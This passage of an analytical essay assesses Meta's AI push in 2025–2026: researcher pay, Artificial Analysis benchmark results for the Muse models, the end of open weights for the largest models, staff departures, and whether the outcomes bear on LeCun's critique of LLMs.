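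Zuckerberg claimed that Meta had the resources to build "the massive infrastructure required". The company had planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and it later trained its largest Muse models at Prometheus, a gigawatt-scale data centre.

Goldman wrote in August 2025 that Meta had reportedly offered some researchers packages of more than $100 million, typically spread over several years. eWEEK's *AI Godfather Slams Meta's $300M Bet on 29-Year-Old Boss* (2026) instead described these as $100 million signing bonuses. The difference matters because someone who leaves early would normally lose part of a multi-year package.

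These sums are small relative to Meta's revenue. TBD Lab had about 100 researchers by June 2026. If each received $100 million over four years, Meta would pay $2.5 billion a year, about 1% of its revenue at the autumn 2026 rate. The real figure is probably lower, since Goldman's number applied only to some of the recruits. Zuckerberg was risking much more on data centres and on the $14.3 billion stake in Scale AI that brought Wang to Meta.

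### The Muse models

Daniel Newman, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told Goldman in August 2025 that the new team would need "a period of acclimation". It took about eight months from then to release Muse Spark, a year after Llama 4. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into a single score, its Intelligence Index, and has tested most of the Muse models:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Weights | Score at release | Compared with rivals at the time |
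|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Closed | 52 | Fourth |
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed | 51 | 5 points behind Claude Opus 4.8 |
| 5 August | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed | 54 | 7 points behind Claude Opus 5 |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Open | | |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed | 61 | Level with GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder Full | Closed | 56 | 2 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 |
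| 9 November | Muse Ember | Closed | 36 | Level with Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model |

Artificial Analysis revised its tests several times, so the scores in different rows are not comparable. Muse Spark's score, for example, went from 52 in April to 43 by August. The last column is more useful for comparison.

Muse Spark ranked behind only Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026). *Life After Llama*, a commentary from DeepLearning.AI, reported that it did well on some health and image tests but fell short in coding and agent work. The next version, 1.1, ranked third among all models tested on one scientific programming benchmark, though several competitors had higher overall scores (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In August, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) placed Meta in a tie for third among American laboratories.

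Meta's best result came in September, when Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Muse Spark 1.3 matched GPT-5.6 Sol at 61 points and cost $0.55 per test task, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's $0.95. Wang called the model "very competitive with frontier models" in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026), which was accurate at the time.

In October Meta announced two larger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. In *Muse Wonder* (2026), Meta claims state-of-the-art results on personal and professional agent tasks. Chen (2026) reports a score of 56 for Wonder Full in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, an article on a minor news site. If the score is correct, Meta was two points from the lead.

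On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a harder version of the index, on which Meta looks much weaker. These are scores from late October to early December, each at the model's highest tested setting:

| Model | Developer | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 | $26.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 | $6.24 |
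| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 55 | $1.27 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 50 | |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 46 | |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 44 | $6.95 |
| Muse Ember 1.1 | Meta | 41 | $0.08 |
| Muse Ember | Meta | 36 | $0.14 |

Muse Wonder trails the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, by 21 points. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* dates Anthropic's model to November, a month after Meta's. The comparison is also slightly unfair to Meta because the table has no score for its strongest model, Wonder Full, which only subscribers to Meta's coding tool can use. Wonder Full led one of the new index's nine tests, on reasoning about professional documents. Muse Wonder's cost is harder to excuse, because GPT-6.1 Sol scored 11 points more for less than a fifth of the price.

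Meta has done better with small models. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) presents Muse Ember as a model for routine work that agents repeat all day. According to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), Muse Ember matched Claude Haiku 5.5 at a third of the cost. Its main weakness was knowledge. It answered only 21% of factual questions correctly, mostly because it declined to answer 64%.

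A month later, on 8 December, Meta released an update that scored 41 at about half the cost (Meta, 2026, *Muse Ember 1.1*). Muse Wonder gets the same score at its second-highest setting but costs almost 60 times as much per task. Zuckerberg had said in July that he was aiming for strong models at very low cost (Weiss, 2026, *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*). That aim suits Meta, which gives its products away to billions of people and has to pay for every answer.

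### The end of open weights for the largest models

Muse Spark was the first Meta model without open weights that Artificial Analysis tested. In his 2025 letter, Zuckerberg had written that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a sign that Meta might retreat from open release. Meta also had a commercial reason to withhold weights, because it charges developers for access to Muse Wonder, and anyone who could download the model could offer it more cheaply.

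Meta did not abandon open release altogether. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that people can run on their own computers. Its Apache 2.0 licence is much less restrictive than Llama's, and Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed Meta back to open weights. Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay alongside the model, again arguing that superintelligence should empower individuals. Thurrott's *Meta Releases Open Source, Open Weight Version* treated the essay as a sign that Zuckerberg's AI strategy was failing, but offered little evidence beyond a low opinion of him.

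Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* reported that Meta also planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. On 4 December Artificial Analysis still listed that model as proprietary, along with Meta's other Spark, Wonder and Ember models. So at the end of 2026 Meta was releasing the weights of a small model and keeping its large ones proprietary. For its best models, Meta has reversed the policy that LeCun helped persuade Zuckerberg to adopt with Llama 2.

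### Whether proven methods made Meta fall behind

LeCun's remark that "you fall behind" was about the GenAI organization before Llama 4, and Wang's team is a different group that claims to work differently. Meta wrote in its October announcement that it had begun a "ground-up overhaul" fourteen months earlier, which would be August 2025. According to DeepLearning.AI's commentary, Meta saw Muse Spark as confirming a redesigned architecture. If this is accurate, Meta recovered after it stopped relying on the old methods, as LeCun would have predicted. But Zuckerberg changed the leaders, the researchers and the computing budget at about the same time, so there is no way to tell which change helped most.

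One result in the October announcement points the other way. Meta's researchers tested Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder Full at several levels of reasoning effort. At each level, they compared the model's score on the kinds of task they had targeted in the later stages of training with its score on other tasks. For a given score on the targeted tasks, Wonder Full did better than Spark 1.3 on the others. The researchers credit its larger and stronger base model. Making the model bigger is about as safe and proved as methods in this field get, and it seems to have helped here, though Meta chose the tasks.

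LeCun might reply that all these models are LLMs and that the whole industry is being cautious. In that case, Meta's position in the table doesn't support his argument, because the companies ahead of it use the same broad approach and none of them overtook it with a world model.

### Who left

LeCun was probably thinking of the GenAI organization's staff when he predicted more departures, but the best-known ones since mid-2025 are of newer recruits:

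- Avi Verma and Ethan Knight returned to OpenAI within two months or so of the new division's launch.
- Rishabh Agarwal, whom Meta had hired from Google DeepMind, left after five months.
- Ruoming Pang went to OpenAI after seven months.
- Andrew Tulloch, who had joined TBD Lab in October 2025, was leaving by September 2026.

eWEEK counted at least eight important departures in the division's first two months. Those cannot confirm a prediction LeCun made in December, but Tulloch's came later. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reported that he had put off leaving until the Muse assistant came out, and that his reasons were unclear. Tulloch was one of the best-paid employees in the technology industry, so his exit after less than a year is a bad sign for a strategy of attracting people with money. It does not suggest a revolt, since he stayed to see the product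 launched. (Albergotti also calls the new models open source, which is wrong for the ones Meta released in September.)

Much less is known about the old GenAI organization. Ahmad Al-Dahle had lost his team by the end of summer 2025, and the October cuts affected the AI product groups, but both came before LeCun spoke. Meta had 66,775 employees on 30 September 2026, nearly 12,000 (15%) fewer than a year earlier. Layoffs of about 8,000 account for most of that drop. LeCun was therefore right that a lot more people would leave Meta, though this was a fairly safe prediction after so many reorganizations. Most of those who left did not choose to, and it is unclear how many had worked on Llama.

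### Whether the hiring paid off

The most visible product of the new team is Muse, a personal assistant that Meta launched on 8 September 2026. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes an agent that people use through an ordinary chat. They can name it and give it an avatar. It has its own virtual computer in Meta's cloud and can work on a task for longer than a typical chatbot.

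On 21 October Zuckerberg told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts. This is a good start for six weeks, but the figure doesn't measure regular use, and Meta can advertise a new app to the 3.64 billion people who use its other apps daily. Zuckerberg said in a statement that "our investments are paying off" (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*).

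Meta's accounts only partly support that. Revenue in the third quarter rose 26% to $64.6 billion. Profit more than tripled, but mainly because a tax charge of nearly $16 billion had depressed it a year earlier. Expenses rose 68%. Without the $9.89 billion charge for a legal settlement over teenagers' mental health, they would still have risen about 36%, faster than revenue. Meta has for years used other kinds of AI to choose which ads and posts to show, so Wang's team cannot simply take credit for the growth.

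Zuckerberg's hiring achieved its most obvious aim, as Meta went from a year without a major model to releasing new ones every month. In September one of them matched strong competitors, but by November Meta was well behind again. A fair judgement at the end of 2026 is that the hiring made Meta competitive again but did not give it the lead, and has not yet shown a clear financial return.

### Why Meta's results cannot settle the argument about LLMs

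Unlike LeCun, Zuckerberg needed AI to provide an assistant that people would use and Meta could afford to run. If Muse gains a billion users and earns more than it costs, he will have been right to put Meta's money into LLMs in 2025, even if they never learn to handle a cup as well as a child does. LeCun could accept that outcome without changing his mind about the limits of LLMs, because he has always said they are useful.

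A score of 100 on the Intelligence Index would not refute LeCun's point about the physical world either. The index gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. An AI system can do all of its tests on a computer, including the physics questions, which don't require moving any objects. Still, a system that did all of that work would be hard to describe as a dead end.

A low score for Meta would not prove LeCun right. Muse Wonder and Claude Fable 5.2 are both LLM-based systems, so a general defect of LLMs cannot explain the 21-point gap between them. Anthropic may have better data, better training methods or more experienced researchers. If anything, Meta's lag shows how much LLM developers could still improve in 2026. A slowdown at all the leading companies would be better evidence for LeCun, as would a world model that reliably does something useful their systems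 cannot.
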